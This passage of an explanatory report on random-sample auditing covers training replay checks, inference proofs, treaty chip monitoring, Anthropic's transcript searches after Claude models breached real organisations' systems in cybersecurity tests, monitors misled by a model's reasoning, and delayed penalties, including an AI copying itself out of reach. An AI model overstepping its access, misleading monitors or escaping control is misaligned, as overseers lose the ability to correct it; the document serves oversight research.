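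European data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than their purpose requires, and in some cases lets people demand that their data be erased. One solution is to encrypt each record with its own key, as Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder does, and to destroy the key when the record must be erased. The hash stays in the tree, so the auditor can still verify the rest of the log. But an inspectee could invent an erasure request for every record that contains a violation. The auditor therefore needs evidence that each request came from a real person, and should treat an erased record without such evidence as a failed one.

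An audit also discloses the records it samples. Karamuk and colleagues describe the sampling rate as a trade-off between privacy and assurance, and point out that repeated audits of the same data reveal a growing share of it. If each audit independently samples 10 percent of the data, seven audits reveal about half of it and 22 reveal 90 percent. This matters most for data that loses its value once outsiders have seen it, such as a secret test set. The problem is smaller for a running log because each period brings new records.

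Replay reveals more than the sampled steps. In ReplayAudit, the auditor receives the checkpoint before each drawn step and all the batches since that checkpoint, including those from steps outside the sample. It also sees the reported loss and parameter change for every step in the run. A client who supplied the training data may not mind this, but a provider with trade secrets or a client who sends an outside auditor might.

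IMMACULATE avoids most of this exposure. The proof hides the model, and the auditor checks only requests that it sent itself while posing as an ordinary customer, so it never sees anyone else's conversation. However, the auditor chooses these requests before the server answers them, so the method works only if the server cannot tell them from real ones. Since the server logs every request anyway, the auditor could instead sample real customers' requests after the server has committed to its answers. There would then be no special audit requests for the server to detect, but the auditor would have to either see the customers' prompts and answers or use a proof that hides those as well.

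## Checking the drawn records by recomputation and by judgement

A reviewer has to decide whether each drawn record shows a violation. Some violations can be detected by recomputation. If a company promised to train a model on a client's data with certain settings, anyone who has the data, the settings and a suitable computer can repeat part of the training and compare the results. Other violations require judgement about an action's context. A log may prove that an AI agent deleted a customer's files, but the auditor can't learn from repeating the run whether the customer wanted them deleted.

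The result of a recomputation is hard to dispute, so recomputation can bring d, the probability that a reviewer recognises a violation in a drawn record, close to 1. But it shows only that the inspectee ran the computation it declared. A training run on forbidden data passes every replay if it was carried out as declared, so somebody still has to compare the declaration with the rules.

The value of d matters as much as the sampling rate. An inspectee is caught only if the auditor draws the record and the reviewer recognises the violation, so the condition for deterrence becomes pd ≥ G/(G + R). At p = 0.10, the loss must be at least 9 times the gain when d is 1, 19 times when d is 0.5, and 99 times when d is 0.1.

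### Replaying training on different machines

ReplayAudit needs special software because ordinary training doesn't give the same result every time. Computers round after each operation, and different processors add the same numbers in different orders. With three significant digits, 1.00 plus 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it at 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. After thousands of training steps, two computers running the same training without any tampering end up with slightly different models.

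*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that tolerates these differences. The inspectee is a provider that trains a model for its owner.

1. The owner publishes the starting model, the data, the settings and the random seeds. These fix every training step in advance, apart from rounding.
2. The provider trains the model and saves its state at regular intervals, for example every 2,000 steps. It then posts a Merkle root of the saved states, and another of the final model, on a blockchain.
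3. A public random value that appears afterwards, hashed together with the two roots, selects the intervals to check.
4. For each selected interval, the provider hands over the saved states at its start and end. The members of a committee each repeat the training from the start state on their own machines.
5. They compare their end states with the provider's and vote. If the majority rejects any interval, the provider loses its fee and some or all of a deposit.

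The saved states form one sequence, and each interval starts from the state where the previous one ended. The first state must match the owner's starting model, and the last must match the delivered model. The provider therefore can't submit a clean interval from another training run.

The committee compares the gradients of the two end states. A gradient lists how strongly a small change in each trained parameter would change the model's error. Su and colleagues chose gradients because some training steps shrink the traces that cheating leaves in the parameters themselves. The committee computes both gradients on the same batch of examples, takes the difference for each parameter, and ranks the differences by size. It then checks 23 points in the ranking, such as the median and the 90th percentile, each against its own limit, because a single overall distance could hide a large change to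 a few parameters.

To set the limits before the provider starts, someone does a short stretch of honest training, replays it on a range of machines, and records the largest differences. Su and colleagues used ten types of processor and tripled the recorded differences to leave a margin.

#### Honest runs that fail

Even before tripling, the limits rejected at most 0.43 percent of honest steps in any of seven setups. The limits transferred less well between datasets. In the worst case, tripled limits set on one dataset rejected 1.1 percent of honest intervals from another. At that rate, an honest provider would fail an audit of 25 intervals about 24 percent of the time. The owner should therefore set new limits for each new kind of data.

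False rejections also weaken deterrence, because the provider then risks the penalty whether or not it cheats. If an honest provider fails the whole audit with probability e, cheating raises the risk only from e to p, and the penalty has to be at least

G(1 − p)/(p − e).

Su and colleagues assume that e is 0.005. This raises the necessary penalty from 19 to 21 times the gain at p = 0.05, and from 99 to 198 times the gain at p = 0.01.

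#### Dishonest runs

To test the check, Su and colleagues altered 200 of 1,000 intervals in each of several training runs. The simulated provider skipped a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, computed at lower precision than promised, or changed the input data. The check caught every altered interval and rejected none of the others. When each interval was a single step, the differences were typically at least 700 times the limit, so these alterations were easy to detect.

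In a harder test, the provider knew the limits and pushed the training towards 100 chosen wrong answers as hard as the limits allowed. In a language model with four billion parameters, the push changed 86 of the 100 answers when there was no check and none within OVIG's limits. An older kind of check, which measures the overall distance between two sets of parameters, became much weaker as the intervals grew longer. At 2,000 steps per interval, every attack on the language model passed it.

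The main version of this test lasted only 100 steps, and pushes that stay within the limits could add up over a longer run. In the language model, the median answer moved about 0.0014 percent of the way to being wrong. If the pushes accumulated at the same rate over a million steps, it would move 14 percent of the way, which might change a few answers that were already close to being wrong. OVIG also excludes attacks on the running averages and other values that some training methods carry from step to step.

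#### What replay costs

Su and colleagues calculate the resources needed for a run of a million steps with a committee of five. Saving a state every 2,000 steps divides the run into 500 intervals.

| Share of intervals replayed | Intervals drawn | Added computing | Deposit required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 3.1% | $2,436 |
| 5% | 25 | 14.3% | $493 |
| 10% | 50 | 28.4% | $256 |
| 15% | 75 | 42.4% | $181 |

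The saved states take up 46 gibibytes, compared with 91 tebibytes if the provider saved one at every step. Both figures are low for modern training, because the run adjusts only 25 million of the model's four billion parameters.

A provider that cheats in one interval escapes a 5 percent audit 95 percent of the time, so the deposit must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. The deposits in the table are far too small for a provider with more to gain. If a third party offered it $100,000 to hide a backdoor in the model, a penalty of 21 times the gain would be $2.1 million. The scheme also relies on an honest majority in the committee, whose members see the owner's data.

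### Proofs for a few chunks

An auditor can avoid replay if the inspectee supplies a mathematical proof that part of its computation was correct. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, apply this to a company that answers customers' requests with a language model. The company divides the computation behind an answer into chunks and commits to the values that pass from each chunk to the next. A later draw selects the chunks that the company must prove it computed correctly.

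The largest test divided the computation of Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, into 163 chunks. The company must always prove the first and last chunks, which tie the computation to the customer's prompt and to the answer. The draw selects 3 of the other 161, so if one of those is bad, the chance of selecting it is 3/161, or 1.86 percent. To deter a company from falsifying one chunk, the penalty would have to be about 53 times the gain.

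Proving the five chunks took 21 minutes, and the auditor checked the proof in 46 seconds without needing the model's parameters. If only one chunk were bad, drawing 20 chunks instead of 3 would raise the chance of selecting it to 12 percent. If eight were bad, a sample of 20 would include at least one 66 percent of the time. A single bad chunk is the hardest case for the auditor, but a company that secretly runs a cheaper model would probably falsify many chunks.

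Repeated audits help catch a company that cheats the same way every time. Lim and Yong calculate that 37 independent audits of three chunks each give an even chance of selecting the bad chunk, and 160 give a 95 percent chance. The draws must be separate, but the company can save money by combining twelve requests into one proof, and those twelve then share a single draw.

The proofs avoid the rounding problem by using whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result on every machine. They therefore apply to a whole-number version of the model. In a test on 334,705 positions in a text, this version and the ordinary one produced the same next token about 85 percent of the time. A proof about the whole-number version doesn't show that the company ran the ordinary one for its customers.

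### Chips that log what they train

Governments might want similar assurance about one another. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how a state could verify that nobody elsewhere was using large numbers of AI chips to train a model in breach of agreed rules. (Chinchilla is a language model.) The design has three parts:

- Firmware on the chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, another name for its parameters, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
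- The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how the weights in the snapshots came about.
- Monitors track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can amass a large number of unregistered ones.

The supply-chain part protects completeness, because an inspector can never draw a chip that isn't on the register.

Large training runs suit random sampling because they occupy many chips for a long time. Suppose a forbidden run uses 1 percent of a country's registered chips, and each of those chips saves a snapshot of the run. Inspecting 300 registered chips at random then gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one snapshot. If only half of the chips in the run save one, the inspectors need to check about 600. The country must not learn which chips the inspectors will choose while it can still replace those chips.

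The developer has to produce a training record that leads to the snapshot, and inspectors have to check that record, because the snapshot alone does not show whether the training was legal. Shavit calls for a variant of proof-of-learning, the older replay method whose distance check performed badly in Su and colleagues' tests. A treaty would need a better check, and percentile limits like OVIG's might provide one. But Shavit also wants to keep models and data confidential, which OVIG doesn't do.

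Later proposals rely less on the chips' own firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A separate device gives inspectors a second record of the same events, so a country that altered its firmware would also have to defeat the device. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much of this technology does not exist yet or has never faced a serious attempt to break it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares several possible agreements and ways to verify them.

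How much judgement inspectors need depends on the treaty's rules. They can check a limit on the computing power used in training mostly by measurement, and replay can show whether the declared amount is plausible. If the treaty banned training models to attack other countries' computers, inspectors would still argue about what a model was for, even if every replay matched.

### Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts

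Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two accounts of its searches for violations of the second kind. It searched transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a task.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

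The review missed a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search relied on an AI agent and overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

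Anthropic made these searches because it had learned from outside news what to look for, and it went through whole collections of transcripts. The audit described here instead draws random samples from a committed log.

The first search missed the January incident because the transcript was not in the set under review, and a random draw from the same set would have missed it too. If the auditor had required a committed entry for every test run, whether or not anyone thought the run had internet access, a random draw could have selected that run.

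The larger search set aside about 472 million transcripts without review by Claude. A random sample of these would check the first scan, but only roughly. If a sample of 3,000 contained no incidents, the auditor could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 472,000 of all the set-aside transcripts contained one.

#### What a random sample would have found

The 141,006 runs contained six with a known violation. A 1 percent sample would have been 1,410 runs, and it would have included at least one of the six with probability

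1 − 0.99⁶ = 0.059,

or about 6 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would have had to draw about 55,000 runs, or 39 percent of the total. If the reviewer recognised only half of the violations, the number would rise to about 111,000.

Finding one violation would not have revealed the others. Four of the six runs belonged to one incident, and the other two incidents had one run each. Even the sample of 55,000 would have had only a 13 percent chance of including a run from each of the three incidents.

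For violations this rare, a search for the right signs works far better than a random sample of any practical size. But nobody at Anthropic ran that search until OpenAI's disclosure suggested it. Random sampling doesn't depend on such a hint, and it would have been much more effective against a common problem.

#### Two verdicts on the same runs

The transcripts showed what the models had done much more clearly than why they had done it. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the models' own conduct. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and they often wrote that the systems they reached were simulated. Six weeks later, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. It now attributed the incidents partly to recklessness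 and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

Researchers reached the second verdict partly by restarting a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changing some of the evidence, and checking whether it acted differently. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried Anthropic most, continued at about the same rate when researchers added signs that the systems were real. It stopped attacking by its original route only when they told it unambiguously that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 responded more to whether access was permitted. It acted against the real system in 69 percent of unmodified repeats, but in only 23 percent when the system carried a notice that access was not permitted.

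An auditor can use this method only if the log identifies the exact version of the model, the inspectee still has that version, and the record contains everything the model had seen. The results also need careful interpretation. Anthropic notes that edited transcripts can't fully reproduce the original situation, and that it relied heavily on other AI models to grade the results.

Checking rules about acts takes less judgement than checking rules about motives. If the rule had been that a model must not enter any system outside a given list, all six runs would have broken it, whatever the models believed. The prompts in these tests did not include such a list, which made the models' conduct harder to judge.

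#### METR's investigation

Nearly everything known about these transcripts comes from Anthropic, which made the models. But it published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its reading of that run. It also agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks.

METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early November 2026. Two other METR publications from that autumn are easy to mistake for them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though they say it made no redactions. METR's report of 5 November covers Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*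 describes it as separate from the investigation of the incidents.

### What determines d

Anthropic also tested whether its routine monitoring, which reads transcripts after the event, would have caught the first three incidents. The first stage is another Claude model, Opus 4.8, working from written instructions, and a second stage filters what the first flags. The results show how much d can vary for a single reviewer.

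- In the Opus 4.7 incident, the monitor flagged about half of the model's actions during the attack, and Anthropic concluded that it would have caught the incident.
- In the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged about 1 percent of the actions and would probably have missed the incident. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50 percent.
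- The third incident involved an unreleased research model. The monitor would have caught it, but probably only because the model eventually wrote that it had done harm.

The percentages apply to single actions, so they are not estimates of d, which applies to whole records. Even at 1 percent, a run of about 1,900 actions produces about 19 flags. An auditor has to decide how many flags justify a closer look, and a lower threshold sends more honest records to human reviewers.

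#### Misleading explanations

In the Mythos 5 transcript, the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. After its own tests of Mythos 5, the UK's AI Security Institute similarly warned that faulty reasoning can make harmful actions look harmless to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, as Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports.

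Hiding the reasoning from reviewers would not fully solve the problem, because the monitor needed it to catch the research model. Leaving it out of the record, as Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder does, would have helped in one of these cases and hurt in the other. It seems better to record the reasoning and use two reviewers, one of whom sees only instructions, actions and results. The auditor would investigate whenever either reviewer objected. This roughly doubles the work of the first reading and will raise more false alarms.

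A record's contents can also be false. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says that 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined when investigating OpenAI's agents were spoofed. This is a second-hand summary of METR's report, but if the figure is right, a reviewer working from transcripts alone would have judged some events that did not happen as written. Reviewers need a second account of the events to detect such records.

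#### Reviewers that resemble the inspectee

A reviewer built from the same model as the inspectee, or from a closely related one, may accept the same bad arguments. Anthropic put nine Claude models in the position of the model that had acted and asked each whether the reasoning so far had been biased. On its own transcript, Mythos 5 admitted bias in about 23 percent of its answers. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, admitted it nearly every time. All nine models come from the same company, so a reviewer related to the inspectee can still be useful.

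The reviewer's judgement also depended heavily on what it was shown. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action separately, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether they came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so for only about 1 percent of its actions. An auditor could therefore have an AI reviewer judge pieces of a record separately before it reads the whole.

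Several reviewers help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Two reviewers who each catch half of the violations will together catch 75 percent if their mistakes are independent, but only 50 percent if they miss the same ones. Ten copies of one model are probably closer to the second case. This is a reason for caution about the search of 481 million transcripts, where Claude reviewed Claude. The search did find the Mythos 5 incident again, but Anthropic already knew about that incident.

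#### Measuring d

The auditor can estimate d, the probability that the reviewer recognises a violation, by planting records with known violations among those it sends for review. If the reviewer recognises 45 of 50, the estimate is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 78 to 97 percent. The planted records have to look like real ones, or the reviewer may treat them differently.

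The estimate applies only to the kinds of violation that the auditor thought to plant. Anthropic's tests before release, for example, had not included an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution, a situation some of its models met. The auditor should also estimate d separately for each kind of violation, because an average near 50 percent could hide 90 percent for theft and 5 percent for sabotage.

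## The delay between act and punishment

After a violation is recognised, somebody still has to impose the penalty, and by then months or years may have passed since the act. The inspectee may care less about a distant loss than an immediate one, and may be out of reach before the penalty arrives.

### Where the time goes

The delay is the time spent waiting for the draw, reviewing the sample, and imposing the sanction. The draw can be almost immediate, so an auditor who draws only once a quarter is choosing to add delay. In NoCherry, the beacon issues the deciding value six seconds after the anchor round, and even a CURBy value takes only a few minutes.

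How long a review takes depends on the number of reviewers. The 500 hours needed to read a sample of 3,000 records would take one person twelve and a half weeks at forty hours a week, and ten people a little over a week. The delay also includes the time before anyone starts reviewing. The April incident at Anthropic was discovered after three months, and for most of that time nobody had started looking.

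The sanction usually takes longest, because the accused can answer and appeal. Paperwork can delay it even when there is little to dispute. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, studied automatic speed cameras in Říčany, a town near Prague. The cameras recorded each offence to the second, but at first the town lacked regulatory approval to send the tickets. Once approval came, the number of tickets overwhelmed the staff. Until the town hired more people and changed its procedures, some drivers waited up to three months for their tickets.

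### What delay costs

Suppose a violator gets its gain G at once and keeps it until the auditor catches it. R now stands for everything the violator loses at that point, including any gain it has to hand back. Compliance is at least as good as violating when

p · s · R ≥ G,

where s is the share of the penalty's deterrent value that survives the delay. If the inspectee discounts future losses at a yearly rate r, and has a yearly hazard h of passing out of the auditor's reach, then after a delay of t years

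s = e^(−(r + h)t).

The exponential means that both rates apply continuously, like interest that compounds at every moment. A company can pass out of reach by going bankrupt, and a person by dying or moving abroad. With discounting at 5 percent, a hazard of 20 percent and a delay of two years, the penalty loses about 10 percent of its value to discounting, and the violator is still within reach with probability 0.67. Together these give s = 0.61. At p = 0.10, the required loss rises from 10 times the gain to about 16.5 times. (If both rates apply only once a year, s is 0.58 and the figure is 17.2.)

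| Delay | s | Required R/G at p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.995 | 10.05 |
| Three months | 0.94 | 10.6 |
| Two years | 0.61 | 16.5 |
| Five years | 0.29 | 35 |
| Ten years | 0.08 | 122 |

At these rates, a three-month review hardly matters, but five years of litigation does. Most of the increase in the required loss comes from the risk that the violator escapes. Over two years, discounting alone would raise the required loss to only 11 times the gain, while the risk of escape alone would raise it to 15 times. An auditor therefore gains more from keeping violators within reach than from making up for their impatience.

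If the penalty cannot exceed 10 times the gain, the auditor can instead raise the audit rate from 10 to 16.5 percent, which requires 65 percent more review. If the reviewer recognises only half of the violations, the required penalty or audit rate doubles. With a two-year delay and a 10 percent audit rate, the penalty must then be 33 times the gain.

The hazard of leaving before punishment must be the hazard for a guilty inspectee, which may leave on purpose. A public beacon lets the inspectee see the sample immediately, so a slow review gives it more time to leave before it is punished.

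The speed of punishment matters much more when the inspectee does not last long. Suppose an operator replaces an AI model after six months on average, and nobody can impose a loss on a retired model. The hazard is then 2 a year. A penalty that arrives after two years would have to be about 600 times the gain, while one that arrives within a week would have to be only 10.4 times the gain.

### Acts that put the violator out of reach

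Some violations end the auditor's power to punish. An AI system might copy itself to a server that nobody can shut down, or an official might steal enough to live comfortably in a country that will not extradite. If the act is certain to succeed, s is zero, so the left side of the condition is also zero, however large the threatened penalty.

A later audit may deter irreversible harm, even though it cannot repair the damage. An employee who leaks a secret cannot take it back, but the employer can still punish the leak, and that threat may deter it. The threat cannot deter an inspectee that values the gain above anything it could lose.

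Attempts to escape may also fail, which gives an audit some hold over them. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds and V its value to the inspectee if it does. Suppose a failed attempt gains nothing and leaves a record, which the auditor draws with probability p and punishes promptly. The attempt does not pay if

(1 − q) · p · R ≥ q · V.

At p = 0.10, deterring an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success requires a penalty of a tenth of V. The penalty must be 10 times V if the chance is 50 percent, and 90 times V if it is 90 percent. Audits can deter attempts that are unlikely to succeed, but a capable inspectee would wait until its chances were good.

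Against such acts, the check has to come before the act takes effect. A fast draw makes this possible for actions that pass through a gateway. The gateway could commit to each request, hold it for the few seconds until the next beacon value, then use that value to select one request in ten for review and release the rest. The inspectee still could not foresee which requests the reviewer would read. But 90 percent of harmful requests would get through, so if even one would be a disaster, the gateway has to hold every request of that kind for review.

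### Bonds, escrow and clawback

The auditor can also require the inspectee to put up something valuable before it acts, such as a bond. The inspectee deposits money with a third party, which returns it after a clean audit. A violator that disappears loses the deposit, so the hazard of escape no longer matters. If the deposit earns interest at the inspectee's discount rate, s returns to 1, and a bond of 10 times the gain deters a single violation at p = 0.10.

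If the bond earns no interest, an honest inspectee loses money because the audit is slow. With a two-year delay, deterring a violation worth $1,000 takes a bond of about $11,050. Getting that sum back in two years is worth $10,000 to the inspectee today, so posting the bond costs it $1,050, slightly more than it could have gained by cheating.

A single bond may also have to cover many violations. An inspectee can forfeit it only once, so if it has already broken the rules several times it has less to lose from doing so again. For n violations the bond B must satisfy

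(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) · B ≥ nG.

Suppose the inspectee has one chance to cheat each day. With p still at 0.10, the bond must be 13 times the gain from one violation if audits are weekly, and 90 times if they are quarterly. Prompt audits allow smaller bonds because fewer actions are unaudited at any time.

Escrow delays the gain as long as the penalty. If a contractor could profit by doing cheap work for a full fee, the client can pay the fee to a third party, which releases it only after the audit. A contractor that disappears before then avoids the penalty but also loses the fee. Since s reduces the gain and the penalty equally, it cancels out, and the required penalty falls back to 9 times the gain. Deferred pay does the same for employees whose bonuses arrive years after the work. Neither method affects a gain that comes from elsewhere, such as a bribe.

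Clawback, which means demanding money back after paying it, is the weakest of these remedies. The payer has to find the recipient and the money, so the full risk of escape remains.

### What an AI could forfeit

If the inspectee is a company that runs an AI system, it can post an ordinary bond. If the inspectee is the AI itself, a bond is harder to find, because it must be something that the AI values when it decides how to act, that others control, and that still matters to the AI when the audit ends. Candidates include the AI's permissions, its computing budget, its continued use, and a promise to preserve its weights. These are conjectures, and the research on delayed punishment described below concerns people.

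Withdrawing permissions seems the most practical punishment. An operator can give an AI agent more freedom after each clean audit and take it away after a bad one. Withdrawing permissions also limits further harm, even if the threat of losing them never influenced the agent. But an agent that cares only about its current task has no reason to protect its permissions for the next one.

Threatening an AI with shutdown or deletion could backfire. The more it stands to lose by staying within the auditor's reach, the more it gains by escaping, which raises V in the condition for attempts. Also, if the developer retrains the model between the act and the penalty, the penalty falls on a successor, and the threat works only if the original model cared what would happen to that successor.

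### Pooling evidence before acting on it

Delay can also improve incentives. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, studied partners who work together again and again but see only imperfect signs of each other's conduct, so bad luck can look like cheating. They compared three changes:

- a lower interest rate, which makes the future count for more;
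- shorter periods during which each partner's action stays fixed;
- a shorter lag before the partners receive the information that has accumulated.

If the partners could observe each other perfectly, all three changes would be equivalent. When they observe each other imperfectly, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible. But when the interest rate is small, the other two changes, including faster reporting, always make less cooperation possible.

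In a simplified audit, suppose a reviewer flags 10 percent of honest weeks and 60 percent of dishonest weeks, and cheating for a week gains $1,000. If the auditor penalizes each flagged week separately, cheating raises the chance of a penalty by 50 percentage points, so a penalty of $2,000 is enough to offset the gain. An honest inspectee then pays $200 a week on average because of false alarms.

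Suppose the auditor looks at two weeks together and imposes a penalty only if the reviewer flags both. An honest inspectee faces a 1 percent chance of the penalty, and cheating in one of the weeks raises this to 6 percent. The penalty must rise to $20,000, but the honest inspectee now pays an average of $200 every two weeks instead of every week. Cheating in both weeks doesn't pay either, because it raises the chance of the penalty to 36 percent.

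| Weeks pooled | Penalty needed | Average cost of honesty per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $200 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $100 |
| 4 | $2 million | $50 |

The auditor has to keep its findings secret in the meantime. If it announced that the first of two weeks was clean, the inspectee could cheat in the second without risk. The auditor can still review the records at once, because only the delay before the inspectee hears the result matters. Obara (2019) credits the 1991 paper with the idea that such a delay can reduce the losses from providing incentives, and extends the analysis to delays of random length.

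Pooling soon requires penalties that few inspectees could pay, such as the $2 million in the last row. It also helps little when false alarms are rare, as they can be with recomputation. It suits violations that need judgement, especially when the penalty is suspending a useful service, because a mistaken suspension hurts both sides.

An auditor who can't avoid a lag may still be able to maintain cooperation in a continuing relationship. *Folk theorems* show that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game by threatening to punish cheating. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* extends such results to cases where observations arrive late but within a known limit, by having players delay their responses. If some observations may take arbitrarily long or never arrive, delayed responses reduce the problem but don't remove it.

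### Stored samples and better tests

A delay can also give the auditor time to find a better test. Sports bodies have done this by keeping athletes' samples and testing them again years later. The International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) reports that laboratories retested 2,727 samples from London and found 73 violations. Most involved anabolic steroids, whose long-lasting traces the laboratories found with a test that did not exist in 2012. The International Olympic Committee withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46.

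The figures for other Games follow the same pattern:

- For Beijing 2008, IOC (2017) counted 4,800 tests during the Games, 1,053 samples selected for retesting, and 62 sanctions by March 2017.
- For Rio 2016, ITA (2026) reported in January that retests had produced ten positive results in total. The laboratories had reported the samples in its latest group of cases as negative in 2016. One of the athletes was a bronze medallist in weightlifting, according to AP's *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests*. In March, ITA (2026) announced another positive result, from a sample more than nine years old.
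- For Paris 2024, ITA counted 6,130 samples and five violations at the first round of testing, with retests still to come.

The 2.7 percent failure rate for the London samples does not show how common doping was among all athletes, because the agency chose the samples by risk, based on the sport, the country and tips from investigations.

The retest results do not show that storing samples deters doping. ITA (2022) calls retesting an additional layer of deterrence and says that cheaters should never feel safe. But the IOC had been retesting samples since the Athens Games of 2004, and dozens of athletes still doped in London. Rio has produced far fewer positive retests than London. Deterrence might be one reason, but so might differences in the number and choice of samples and in what the first tests could already detect.

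The retests do show that time can raise d, the chance that a reviewer recognises a violation. An athlete in 2012 could find out which tests the laboratories used and choose drugs and doses to pass them, but had to guess what the laboratories would be able to detect in 2020. An AI system that knows the weaknesses of today's reviewers would likewise have to guess those of later ones. In the Mythos 5 transcript, Anthropic's newer models recognised biased reasoning that Mythos 5 itself mostly denied, so later reviewers of a stored log may recognise violations that the first ones missed.

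Retesting works best as an addition to prompt review. Suppose the first review recognises 10 percent of violations of some kind, and a review eight years later would recognise 60 percent, including all those found the first time. With discounting at 5 percent and no risk of escape, s after eight years is 0.67. The two reviews together then deter as much as an immediate review with

d = 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.67 = 0.44.

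At p = 0.10, the required loss falls from 100 times the gain to 23 times. If there is also a 20 percent yearly hazard of escape, s is only 0.14 and the required loss is still 60 times the gain. A bond would help, though few inspectees would leave one in place for eight years.

Storage also needs an end date. Samples collected in London could be kept for eight years, and those collected from 2015 onwards can be kept for ten. ITA (2026) reports that all samples from the Winter Games in Milan and Cortina will be kept for the ten-year maximum, and that they had produced no violations as of April. An inspectee that knows the end date only has to stay ahead of advances in testing until then, and the records have to survive that long. The IOC set aside up to $5 million for its storage and retesting programme.

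Withdrawing a medal is an incomplete form of clawback, because the cheat has already enjoyed the victory and the new owner receives the medal years late.

### Two tax experiments

Some experiments suggest that people behave better when they have to wait to learn whether they have been found out. Muehlbacher, Mittone and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty resolution in tax experiments*, paid 52 students in Italy 20 euros each for doing crossword puzzles. Each student owed 6 euros in tax and put whatever they chose to pay into an envelope. An experimenter threw a die to decide whether to open it, with a one in six chance of an audit. A student caught cheating had to pay the missing tax plus twice that amount as a fine.

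For 25 of the students, the experimenter threw the die as soon as they handed over the envelope. The other 27 handed it over and came back three weeks later for the throw. Everyone knew the procedure before paying.

| | Immediate audit | Audit after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in full | 7 of 25 (28%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Median payment of those who cheated | €0 | €4 |

The difference of 31 percentage points is large but uncertain, because the groups were small. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 57 points. Muehlbacher and colleagues ask for replications, particularly outside Italy.

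In both groups the die was rolled after the students had filed, so no student could have known the outcome beforehand. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of waiting. It did not test a draw made before filing, so it gives no evidence that drawing after the act deters better.

In both groups, withholding all 6 euros would have earned a student 3 euros on average, since it saved 6 euros with probability 5/6 and cost an extra 12 with probability 1/6. Muehlbacher and colleagues suggest that dread led students to pay in full anyway. People dislike waiting for possible bad news, and an honest return spares them the wait. In this experiment, dread seems to have outweighed any tendency to discount a fine three weeks away. The students also had little chance of avoiding a fine by not returning, since both groups had left their student books as a deposit.

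*Delayed feedback on tax audits affects compliance and fairness perceptions* (Kogler, Mittone and Kirchler, 2016) tested a much shorter wait. In Vienna, 126 students filed taxes for 22 periods in a session of about half an hour, with a stated audit probability of about 15 percent. Some learned their audit results after each period and the others only at the end. The students with delayed feedback paid 69 percent of the tax they owed, compared with 51 percent for those with immediate feedback.

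The researchers had fixed the audits in periods 3, 12 and 21 for everyone, without telling the students. This kept the groups comparable, but a student who had known the schedule could have cheated safely in the other 19 periods. Again, the experiment tests the effect of waiting, not of when the auditor draws the sample.

The gap grew gradually as compliance fell in the group with immediate feedback. People tend to give too little weight to a rare event when they repeatedly see that no audit has taken place, and too much when they have only read about the risk. In a questionnaire afterwards, the students with delayed feedback rated the chance of detection and the severity of the fines higher, although the rules were the same for everyone.

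They also rated the authorities as less fair, at 4.7 on a nine-point scale against 6.4 in the other group, and were more accepting of tax cheating in real life. Kogler and colleagues warn that delay might therefore undermine honesty in the long run, but their experiment was too short to test this.

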